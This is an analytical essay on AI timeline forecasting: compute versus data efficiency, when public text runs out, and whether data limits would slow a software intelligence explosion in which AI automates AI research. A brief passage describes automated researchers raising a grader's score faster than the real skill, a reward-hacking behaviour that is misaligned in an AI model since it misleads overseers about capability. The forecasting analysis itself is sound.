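In 2023, Epoch AI published a simpler model, the Direct Approach, which estimates the requirement using the Chinchilla formula instead of the brain. It considers a language model that can write scientific papers a human judge can't easily tell from a scientist's. The closer the language model's predictions are to the best possible, the more text a judge has to read before noticing a difference. Epoch AI guessed that the judge should need between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, based on the length of a typical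 paper, and that people need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge. These guesses imply a target loss, which the Chinchilla formula converts into parameters, tokens and effective compute.

The model then simulates many possible futures and counts the share in which

efficiency × spending × FLOP per dollar > requirement

by a given year. Its default rate of efficiency growth was about 2.5 times a year, which Erdil and Besiroglu had measured on image classifiers. Epoch AI adjusted this rate with an internal poll on how well it would apply to other kinds of AI. In 57 per cent of simulations, effective compute passed the requirement by 2030, and the median year was 2029. Epoch AI cautioned that these results were not its overall view.

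The Direct Approach uses data in calculating the compute requirement but assumes there will always be enough of it. If the requirement is 10³⁰ effective FLOP, a compute-optimal run would use about 5,800 trillion tokens with the 2022 Chinchilla constants, or 1,500 trillion with the refit. If only 300 trillion tokens exist, data efficiency would have to improve about 19-fold or 5-fold, respectively, to allow such a run without repeating text or making the model larger than is optimal.

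#### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario, also multiplies training compute by software efficiency in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group uses trends in what AI systems can do to estimate the effective compute required. The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all of a leading company's human programmers. The original version used METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need and calculated the effective compute at which the trend would reach it.

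In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that the uplift is now 2, that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On his estimates, the uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The full model adjusts this figure for changes in compute, staff and the automation of research.

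In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The later update moved these forecasts slightly earlier and specified that they assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it.

None of the three methods includes a stock of data. The group acknowledges that its model implicitly treats data progress as proportional to algorithmic progress. Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a little, especially if synthetic data can't fully replace real data. In December 2025 he adjusted the model's median of late 2030 to mid-2032 for his own forecast. His two main reasons were possible data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model, but he didn't say how much each contributed.

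### How soon the text would run out

Illustrative numbers show how much this omission could matter. Suppose physical training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and compute efficiency by a factor of 3, a rate Epoch AI has used for the combined effect of new training techniques and better data. Suppose also that a developer now trains on 15 trillion tokens from a usable stock of 300 trillion, using each token once.

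Effective compute grows by 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times a year. Under the condition for compute-optimal training, effective data grows in proportion to effective compute raised to the power α/(α + β). With the 2022 exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, this power is 0.34/0.62, or about 0.55. Effective data therefore grows by

13.5^0.548 ≈ 4.17 times a year.

The yearly growth in actual tokens is 4.17 divided by the yearly gain in data efficiency. If all of the efficiency gain is in parameters, data efficiency stays the same, and the developer needs 4.17 times as many tokens each year. If the gain is split evenly, data efficiency grows by a factor of √3, or 1.73, and the developer needs 4.17/1.73 = 2.41 times as many. If the gain is all in data, the developer needs 4.17/3 = 1.39 times as many.

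The training set can grow 20-fold before it reaches 300 trillion tokens, so the stock lasts ln 20 / ln(growth in tokens) years.

| Where the efficiency gain comes from | Growth in tokens per year | Growth in parameters per year | Years until the stock runs out | Years with the 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 4.17 | 1.08 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Half parameters, half data | 2.41 | 1.87 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
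| Data only | 1.39 | 3.24 | 9.1 | 17.6 |

Compute efficiency grows threefold a year in every row, so a forecaster who knows only that figure can't tell whether the text will run out in about two years or in nine, or even seventeen with the refitted exponents. When only parameters become more efficient, the model barely needs to grow, so almost all the extra compute goes into processing more text.

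Suppose a capability requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, which would be reached in 2.7 years under the usual method. By then, a compute-optimal run would need about 660 trillion tokens if all of the gains were in parameters, 150 trillion if they were evenly split, and 36 trillion if they were all in data. The forecast is feasible in the last two cases, but in the first the text would run out about half a year before the forecast date.

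Progress would continue past that point, because the developer could still use larger models or repeat the text. Each doubling of the usable stock, from whatever source, adds 0.5 years if the gains are in parameters, 0.8 if evenly split, and 2.1 if in data. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that four passes through the text are worth 3.7 times as much as one, which would extend the three dates to about 3, 5 and 13 years. Qin and colleagues' experiments suggest that very large models would gain less from repetition.

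The size of the stock is also uncertain, but knowing it precisely wouldn't be enough to predict how long the text would last. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last 2.9 years if the gains were only in parameters, while 300 trillion tokens would last 3.4 years if the gains were split evenly.

#### Small models trained on extra text

Suppose the developer in the example wants a model that takes less compute to run, and trains it on four times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. With the same training compute, the model has half as many parameters and uses twice as many tokens, so the starting dataset is 30 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps this ratio, the stock lasts 1.6, 2.6 or 7.0 years instead of 2.1, 3.4 or 9.1.

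If the 15 trillion tokens already reflect such a policy, the developer could return to the compute-optimal split when text becomes scarce. That would halve the text needed for a training run that uses the same compute and extend the three dates to 2.6, 4.2 and 11.2 years, but the model would be larger and take more compute to run.

At the extreme, a developer might keep the model the same size and use all the additional compute to process more text. The number of training tokens would then grow by a factor of 4.5 a year wherever the efficiency gains came from, so the stock of text would run out after 2.0 years in all three cases. Better data efficiency would still lower the loss, but it wouldn't make the text last longer.

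If much of the threefold yearly gain comes from filtering, the stock of usable text is smaller than the stock of all public text, because developers discard many of the pages they collect.

### Forecasts of the data stock

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. They forecast that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or slightly earlier if developers trained small models on extra text. They expected that synthetic data, other kinds of data and better data efficiency might allow progress to continue after that.

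That period has now begun. Of the open models mentioned earlier, those with published figures trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of the estimated stock. The developers of the strongest closed models don't usually publish their token counts. Patel's range of tens to hundreds of trillions runs from a small fraction of the stock to nearly all of it, so it is unclear how close the leading companies are to the limit.

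AI capabilities have nevertheless continued to improve. The AI Futures Project estimates that they are currently improving by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data the more likely explanation. Such a rise would be expected if developers were improving their data instead of just collecting more of it.

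In a discussion of Beren Millidge's essay on better training data, two participants disagreed about whether a shortage of training text is still to come, though neither gave measurements. One expected text to run out between 2028 and 2031 and progress to slow as a result. The other replied that developers had in some sense already run out, and that progress continued because they were producing more data themselves.

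#### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Millidge describes synthetic text that targets particular skills, and also reinforcement learning environments, such as close copies of popular websites where a model can practise tasks. Both let developers produce data for skills that public text covers badly, so the stock of public text no longer limits every skill a model can learn.

Reinforcement learning still depends on training with text. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work well because language models had become good enough to complete some tasks by chance and earn a reward. A model that never succeeds gets no useful feedback. Someone also has to build each environment and decide what counts as success, which is easier for mathematics and programming than for management or scientific judgement.

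Moving compute into reinforcement learning would delay the shortage only modestly. In the earlier example, a developer that switched half of its compute from text to reinforcement learning would need about a third less text. This would delay the shortage by 0.3 years if the efficiency gains were in parameters, 0.4 years if they were evenly split, and 1.2 years if they were in data. The calculation doesn't include the skills the model would learn in its practice environments, which would be the larger benefit.

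Reinforcement learning may also run short of compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they couldn't keep increasing reinforcement learning compute at the same pace. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that this increase explained the faster progress since 2024, and expected a slowdown once reinforcement learning took up most of the training budget. The slowdown hadn't appeared by the first quarter of 2026. New models continued the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

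Millidge sees the need for so many custom environments as a reason to expect slightly longer timelines. If developers have to cover every skill with expert examples, he argues, reaching general intelligence this way would be slow and very expensive. A commenter on the essay offers an opposing view, in which companies keep finding skills their models lack, build training data for them, and automate most jobs within a decade or so. Models might also need less training for each new skill as they learn more, and AI could help build the environments.

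The commenter points out that nobody knows how much it would cost to give every major occupation the attention that programming and mathematics have received. Without that figure, it's hard to say how far made-to-order data can replace public text. Data efficiency will largely determine how quickly automation spreads from one job to the next if each new job needs its own costly dataset, but the cost of data will matter much less if skills transfer easily.

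### Which questions each measure suits

Compute efficiency is the better measure for forecasting when an existing capability will become cheap enough to spread. Suppose the first model to reach some capability costs $500 million to train. At constant compute prices, training an equivalent model will cost $500,000 after about 6.3 years if compute efficiency triples each year, or after three years if it improves tenfold a year. Enough training data already exists, because the first developer used it, although some of it may be private. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that could help novices develop biological weapons. If compute efficiency improves quickly, novices may be able to afford to train such a model soon after the leading companies do.

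Data efficiency matters more for work that leaves few records, such as running a particular factory or diagnosing a rare disease. Suppose a field has 1 billion tokens of useful records and current methods would need 100 billion. Data efficiency would have to improve 100-fold, which would take five years at the rate of 2.5 times a year from Ho and colleagues' regression, or 44 years at the 11 per cent a year implied by Patel and Han's comparison of recipes. Neither rate is a reliable measure of data efficiency, so a forecast for such a field could easily be wrong by decades, even if the trend in compute efficiency were known exactly.

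Forecasting when AI will first reach a new capability can require both measures. Compute efficiency is enough while developers can find or produce the data they need. Once they can't, improvements in parameter efficiency no longer lower the best loss they can reach, and the forecast depends on data efficiency and the supply of new data.

Programming may never reach that point, because computers can check much of the work and developers can create as many practice tasks as they can afford. Kokotajlo considers poor data efficiency one of the two most plausible limitations of current AI systems, but doubts that companies need to overcome it to automate most AI research. He thinks that much larger versions of current systems, trained in far more varied environments, might be enough, and that learning from all the copies in use at once might compensate for learning slowly from each example.

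The AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would include many fields with little data. Extending the trend in compute efficiency to that milestone requires assuming either that developers can produce enough data for those fields or that AI systems will come to need much less of it.

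## Forecasts of AI research speeding itself up

Most timeline forecasts start from the past rate of software progress. That rate could rise sharply if AI systems took over AI research, because each improvement would make the AI systems working on the next one more capable or more numerous. In a hypothetical version of this process, called a software intelligence explosion, software improves faster and faster without much more hardware. Forecasters judge how likely this is largely from one number, r, which they calculate from compute efficiency.

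### The returns parameter

Epoch AI defines r, a measure of the returns to research, so that doubling cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency, and if r is 2, it quadruples it.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and that each doubling of compute efficiency doubles the amount of research they do in a month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

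2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This factor is below 1 when r is above 1, so progress accelerates. The table shows how long the doublings would take if the first took four months.

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25 months | 21 years | 57 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 2.5 months | 1.4 months | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 1 month | 5 days | 1.1 years |

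AI systems would still contribute to research if r were below 1, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

The assumption that research doubles along with compute efficiency is strong. Training a model with less compute doesn't by itself let a company run more copies of the finished model, which depends on inference efficiency. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill point out that in most models of an explosion, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, although unlimited copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little. These models also put no limit on how much research can be done in parallel, while real researchers often have to wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next.

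### Estimating r from compute efficiency

If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the growth of effort as the average growth in human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, weighted by what companies spend on each.

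Ho and Whitfill make a similar calculation for OpenAI since late 2022. They estimate continuous growth rates of 1.3 a year for compute and 0.85 for staff. They give compute two thirds of the weight, so effort grows at about 1.15 a year. For compute efficiency they use 1.1, or a tripling every year, which makes r about 0.95. With the same growth in effort, r exceeds 1 if compute efficiency grows more than 3.2-fold a year, which is well inside the range of published estimates.

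They also measured effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates of r were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but they were very uncertain. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas from others. Transformers, for example, use a type of connection between layers inspired by work on image recognition. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out academic research, which probably grows more slowly, so including it would raise r.

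#### Two opposing corrections

In the February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Ho argues that existing estimates of r need two corrections. The first raises r. Existing estimates assume that compute efficiency triples every year, but Ho's best guess is that it grows tenfold. Ho expects this correction to increase r several-fold, but by the calculation above r would roughly double, from 0.95 to 2.0, because it depends on the logarithm of the yearly multiplier.

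The second correction lowers r. Some algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, so part of the measured progress came from growing compute budgets rather than research. During a software intelligence explosion, training compute would grow slowly if at all. In Forethought's example, algorithmic progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve r. An r of 1.2 would become 0.6, and ten doublings of efficiency would take 57 years instead of about two.

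Nobody has measured how large this correction should be. MIT FutureTech, where Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments, attributes 91 per cent of the gain extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale. The share that would have been lost with constant compute could be smaller, because a company already training at the largest scale would get the full advantage of a Transformer as soon as it switched. Only the part of the advantage that appeared as training runs grew depends on growing budgets.

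A shortage of compute for experiments could reduce r further. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute. If compute has a weight of two thirds and experiment compute stays fixed, r falls to a third of its original value. If research can't keep growing without more experiment compute, there is no explosion, whatever the value of r.

| Growth of compute efficiency per year | r | r if half the growth needed larger training runs | r if experiment compute is also fixed |
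|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The first row uses the combined gain from newer recipes and data in small experiments, and the other rows use the older estimate and Ho's best guess.

Ho concludes that these corrections make a software intelligence explosion less likely but don't rule it out. Ho estimates about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in compute efficiency within a year once AI systems do AI research. In the comments on Epoch AI's newsletter, a reader objected that *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's model already include the shortage of experiment compute. Ho replied that the argument was meant to cover both training and experiments.

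Better training data might avoid some of these limits. Ho suggests that AI systems could drive an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, which would not necessarily require larger training runs. But Ho and Whitfill write that their confidence in an explosion could fall if most past progress came from better data. These views are consistent if better data saves compute but AI systems would struggle to keep improving the data by themselves.

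### Forethought's case that data would not stop an explosion

Forethought's September 2026 article considers whether a shortage of data could prevent an explosion. It examines when limits on data quantity, quality or coverage (whether the data includes the necessary skills at all) might slow progress.

Forethought accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place. Developers have plenty of code to train on, but few records of good research judgement, such as how experienced scientists choose which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning on one task helps little with others, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

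In Forethought's account, the explosion starts roughly when a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human staff alone. People and AI systems together might then supply ten times as much thinking as the people alone. If thinking accounts for half of research progress and compute for the rest, software would improve about three times as fast (√10).

Forethought then examines four ways in which data might still hold back progress, and answers two of them by appealing to better algorithms. The first is that AI systems would need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought replies that automated researchers would find a far more data-efficient learning algorithm before then. The second is that training sets can't keep growing exponentially. Forethought replies that software progress means needing less compute and less data,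 so an explosion doesn't require more data. It accepts that the other two would hold back progress.

#### Data better than people can produce

Much of the recent improvement in training data has come from making better use of what people already know, through filtering, expert demonstrations and practice tasks. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples.

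AI systems can no longer improve by copying human experts once they surpass them. Forethought expects the systems to then produce demonstrations better than any in their training data by spending more compute on each one, or to design tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. It thinks this will work but will be harder than using human knowledge. Data in many areas is already close to the level of top experts, so if software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, losing expert examples may slow progress only slightly.

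#### Techniques nobody has written about

Forethought calls the other drawback a "paradigm tax". Current models can work with Transformers because they trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use them. If AI systems invent a replacement, there will be no such collection for it, and models that need many examples to learn an idea will not learn it from a few papers. Adopting their own inventions could therefore make AI systems worse at AI research.

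AI systems could write a large and varied collection of examples for each new technique, but this would take compute, and models often learn less from text written by models than from text written by people. Forethought also notes that AI systems would have an advantage over human researchers, because thousands of copies of a model could practise a new technique at once, while no person has ten years' experience with it.

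The size of this tax depends on data efficiency. Two companies with the same r could face very different taxes if one's models learned a new technique from ten papers and the other's needed a million examples.

#### Slower progress that still accelerates

Forethought expects data problems to lengthen each stage of an intelligence explosion without changing whether each stage is faster than the last. In its example, going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI takes four months, and reaching superintelligence takes one more. If data problems stretch these stages to six months and one and a half, the second still takes a quarter as long as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

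This works only if the difficulty grows by about the same proportion at every stage. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11 per cent less time than the last. If data problems made each doubling take 13 per cent longer relative to the one before, on top of the difficulty already included in r, the acceleration would disappear. With an r of 2, data problems would have to add more than 41 per cent to the time for each successive doubling. Forethought's argument is therefore much safer if r is well above 1.

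Forethought gives reasons to expect each stage of improvement above human level to be equally hard. Human experts cannot help with either the first stage or the second, and each new technique starts without a human literature. But checking the quality of data could become harder as AI systems take on harder problems, which would make later stages harder. Forethought also describes a case in which improvement would become easier. Data may get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human level. If so, this has already been slowing progress, and the slowing would end once AI systems passed that level.

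One reader of the article suggests that an accelerating explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI systems are about as data-efficient as people, because research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, and the judgement of a system that needs a lot of data to learn would soon be out of date. Forethought expects AI systems to compensate with speed, greater numbers and extra checking. It also expects people to keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce for a while. They disagree about how much of research depends on learning quickly from a few results.

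### Whether software progress reduces the need for data

Forethought's answer on data quantity depends on its premise that software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute. But the trends that forecasters extend to estimate r measure only the reduction in compute, and a gain in compute efficiency can leave the need for text unchanged or increase it, as the change from Gopher to Chinchilla did.

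An explosion also has to produce new capabilities, not just reproduce old ones with less compute. Suppose a developer has a compute-optimal training run on 15 trillion tokens, and its researchers raise compute efficiency 1,000-fold on the same hardware. With the 2022 Chinchilla exponents, the new compute-optimal run needs about 44 times as much effective data. How many actual tokens that requires depends on where the efficiency gain came from.

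| Source of the 1,000-fold gain | Tokens in the new run | Parameters compared with the old run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter efficiency only | 660 trillion | 44 times fewer |
| Half parameters, half data | 21 trillion | 1.4 times fewer |
| Data efficiency only | 0.7 trillion | 23 times more |

In the first case, the developer needs more than twice the estimated stock of public text. It can process 44 times as much text with the same compute if its model is 44 times smaller, which is what the formula recommends when only parameters have become more efficient. This counters Forethought's argument that data couldn't grow by orders of magnitude during an explosion because training compute would stay roughly constant.

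If the developer keeps the same 15 trillion tokens, improvements in parameter efficiency eventually stop helping. With either set of Chinchilla constants, even an unlimited improvement is equivalent to only a 50- to 60-fold increase in effective compute, or fewer than six doublings. A developer that had been training small models on extra text would have more room to improve, and practice data from reinforcement learning could prolong the gains. But an r calculated from compute efficiency does not account for this limit.

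The premise therefore needs separate evidence that data efficiency has improved. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much data efficiency in training language models has increased. *The data black hole at the center of AI* expresses a similar doubt and attributes most recent progress to more and better data. If an explosion compressed ten years of progress into one, data efficiency would rise 2.8-fold at the rate of 11 per cent a year implied by newer recipes. At the factor of 2.5 a year from the regression on published models, it would rise about 9,500-fold, and only this larger gain would close much of the gap with people.

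Forethought also accepts that much of the measured gain in compute efficiency may come from better data. If so, past software progress depended on new data even when the amount of data stayed the same, and forecasting an explosion from that progress assumes that AI systems can keep supplying better data.

### What automated researchers could do about data

Past trends may be weak evidence of how fast data efficiency could improve, because developers with plenty of web text had little reason to work on it. Automated researchers could make it their main goal. As Forethought points out, they also wouldn't need more data to run more experiments, since they could test thousands of algorithms on the same text. Entrants in the Slowrun contest all train on the same 100 million tokens, and they made large gains within months.

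However, many of those gains took far more compute, which would be scarce in a software intelligence explosion. Researchers would have to find methods that improve both measures, as the changes to network design did, and then show that they work in larger models. Tests on small datasets take little compute, but they can't establish whether a method works at larger scale.

Forethought suggests that AI systems could need less real-world data through better training algorithms, learning within a prompt, practice on synthetic data, or an entirely new approach to machine learning. It also suggests rewarding a model for each useful step in a task instead of only for the final result, which would extract more information from every attempt. Forethought expects this change to give a single large gain, which couldn't drive an explosion by itself.

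Improving data quality may also be easier to automate than it sounds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, notes that automated researchers could directly test many of the kinds of improvements made to training data in the past. They could train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that gives the best results. Data improvements, which contributed more than newer recipes in experiments covering 2019 to 2025, might therefore come much faster once AI systems do the research.

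This process needs a trustworthy test of whether the data is better. Such tests exist for programming and mathematics, though even there they can mislead. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. An automated researcher that selected data by such a score could raise the score much faster than the skill it is meant to measure. Selecting data also can't add knowledge that the original collection lacks.

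Dwarkesh Patel asks whether AI systems that need enormous amounts of data can solve the remaining research problems on the way to human-like learning. He leaves the question open, and criticises both people who dismiss any speed-up and those who assume that automated research leads straight to superintelligence. AI systems that learn inefficiently can still discover an efficient learning algorithm by comparing many candidates in experiments. This is harder if the algorithm requires a new idea that few existing papers would help them recognise.

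Tom Davidson of Forethought is optimistic that automated researchers will quickly find a more data-efficient way for AI to learn, because people show that efficient learning is possible. In Transformer's news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed responds that inventing new approaches is probably what automated researchers will be worst at. He also argues that AI research includes skills for which little usable data exists, such as running huge computing clusters and coordinating many projects. He thinks that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting the recordings and learning to use them would take many months.

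Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, reports that a shortage of experts already limits this work. Environments are therefore hard to build today, but AI systems that matched those experts might be able to build them. Davidson and Reed both expect new discoveries to be necessary, and disagree mostly about whether those discoveries would take months or years.

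### Automating the rest of the economy

AI systems would be trained mainly to do AI research during an intelligence explosion, so they would have learned little about most other jobs by the end. Forethought still guesses that they would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

Its main reason is that learning algorithms transfer to new fields better than trained models do. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm that trained it, can learn either game. Researchers designed transformers for text, but the architecture also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Developers could invent an algorithm using programming and mathematics, test it on accounting software or unfamiliar video games, and keep the versions that work on both.

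Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which algorithm is best without testing them on a varied set of real problems. Forethought's plan includes some real-world tests, but it is unclear how many would be needed. The past successes are encouraging, but researchers chose those examples after seeing that the algorithms transferred, so the examples don't show how often a promising new algorithm fails outside the field where it was developed.

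AI systems would then need data about each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Whether that is enough depends on data efficiency. Suppose a person takes five years to become good at the job. An AI system that learned as efficiently as a person would need less than two days of recording by the 1,000 people. One that needed 100 times as much experience would need six months of recording by the same 1,000 people, and one that needed 1,000 times as much would need five years.

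Companies might refuse to share their records, since competitors could use an AI system trained on them. Forethought thinks AI developers could offer a company more money than it would earn by keeping its data private, or train a separate system that only that company could use. A separate system protects the company but slows learning, because the developer can't combine data from several firms.

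Forethought also shows why generous offers might fail. In one example, three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry's profits would rise from $3 to $9. If only two sold, profits would be $5, but the third company could demand $4 because its data would be scarce. When all three sell, at least one gets no more than $3 and would do better by holding out, so the deal could collapse even though everyone could gain from it.

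Reed objects that much of the necessary data doesn't exist in any company's files. Text about negotiating or running a business mostly describes the work without recording each step and its result. Better data efficiency lets a model learn more from existing records, but it can't help where there are none. Some information, such as how customers will respond to a new product, appears only when someone offers them the product. Reed therefore expects AI systems to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, at a pace that depends partly on how long each attempt takes to succeed or fail.
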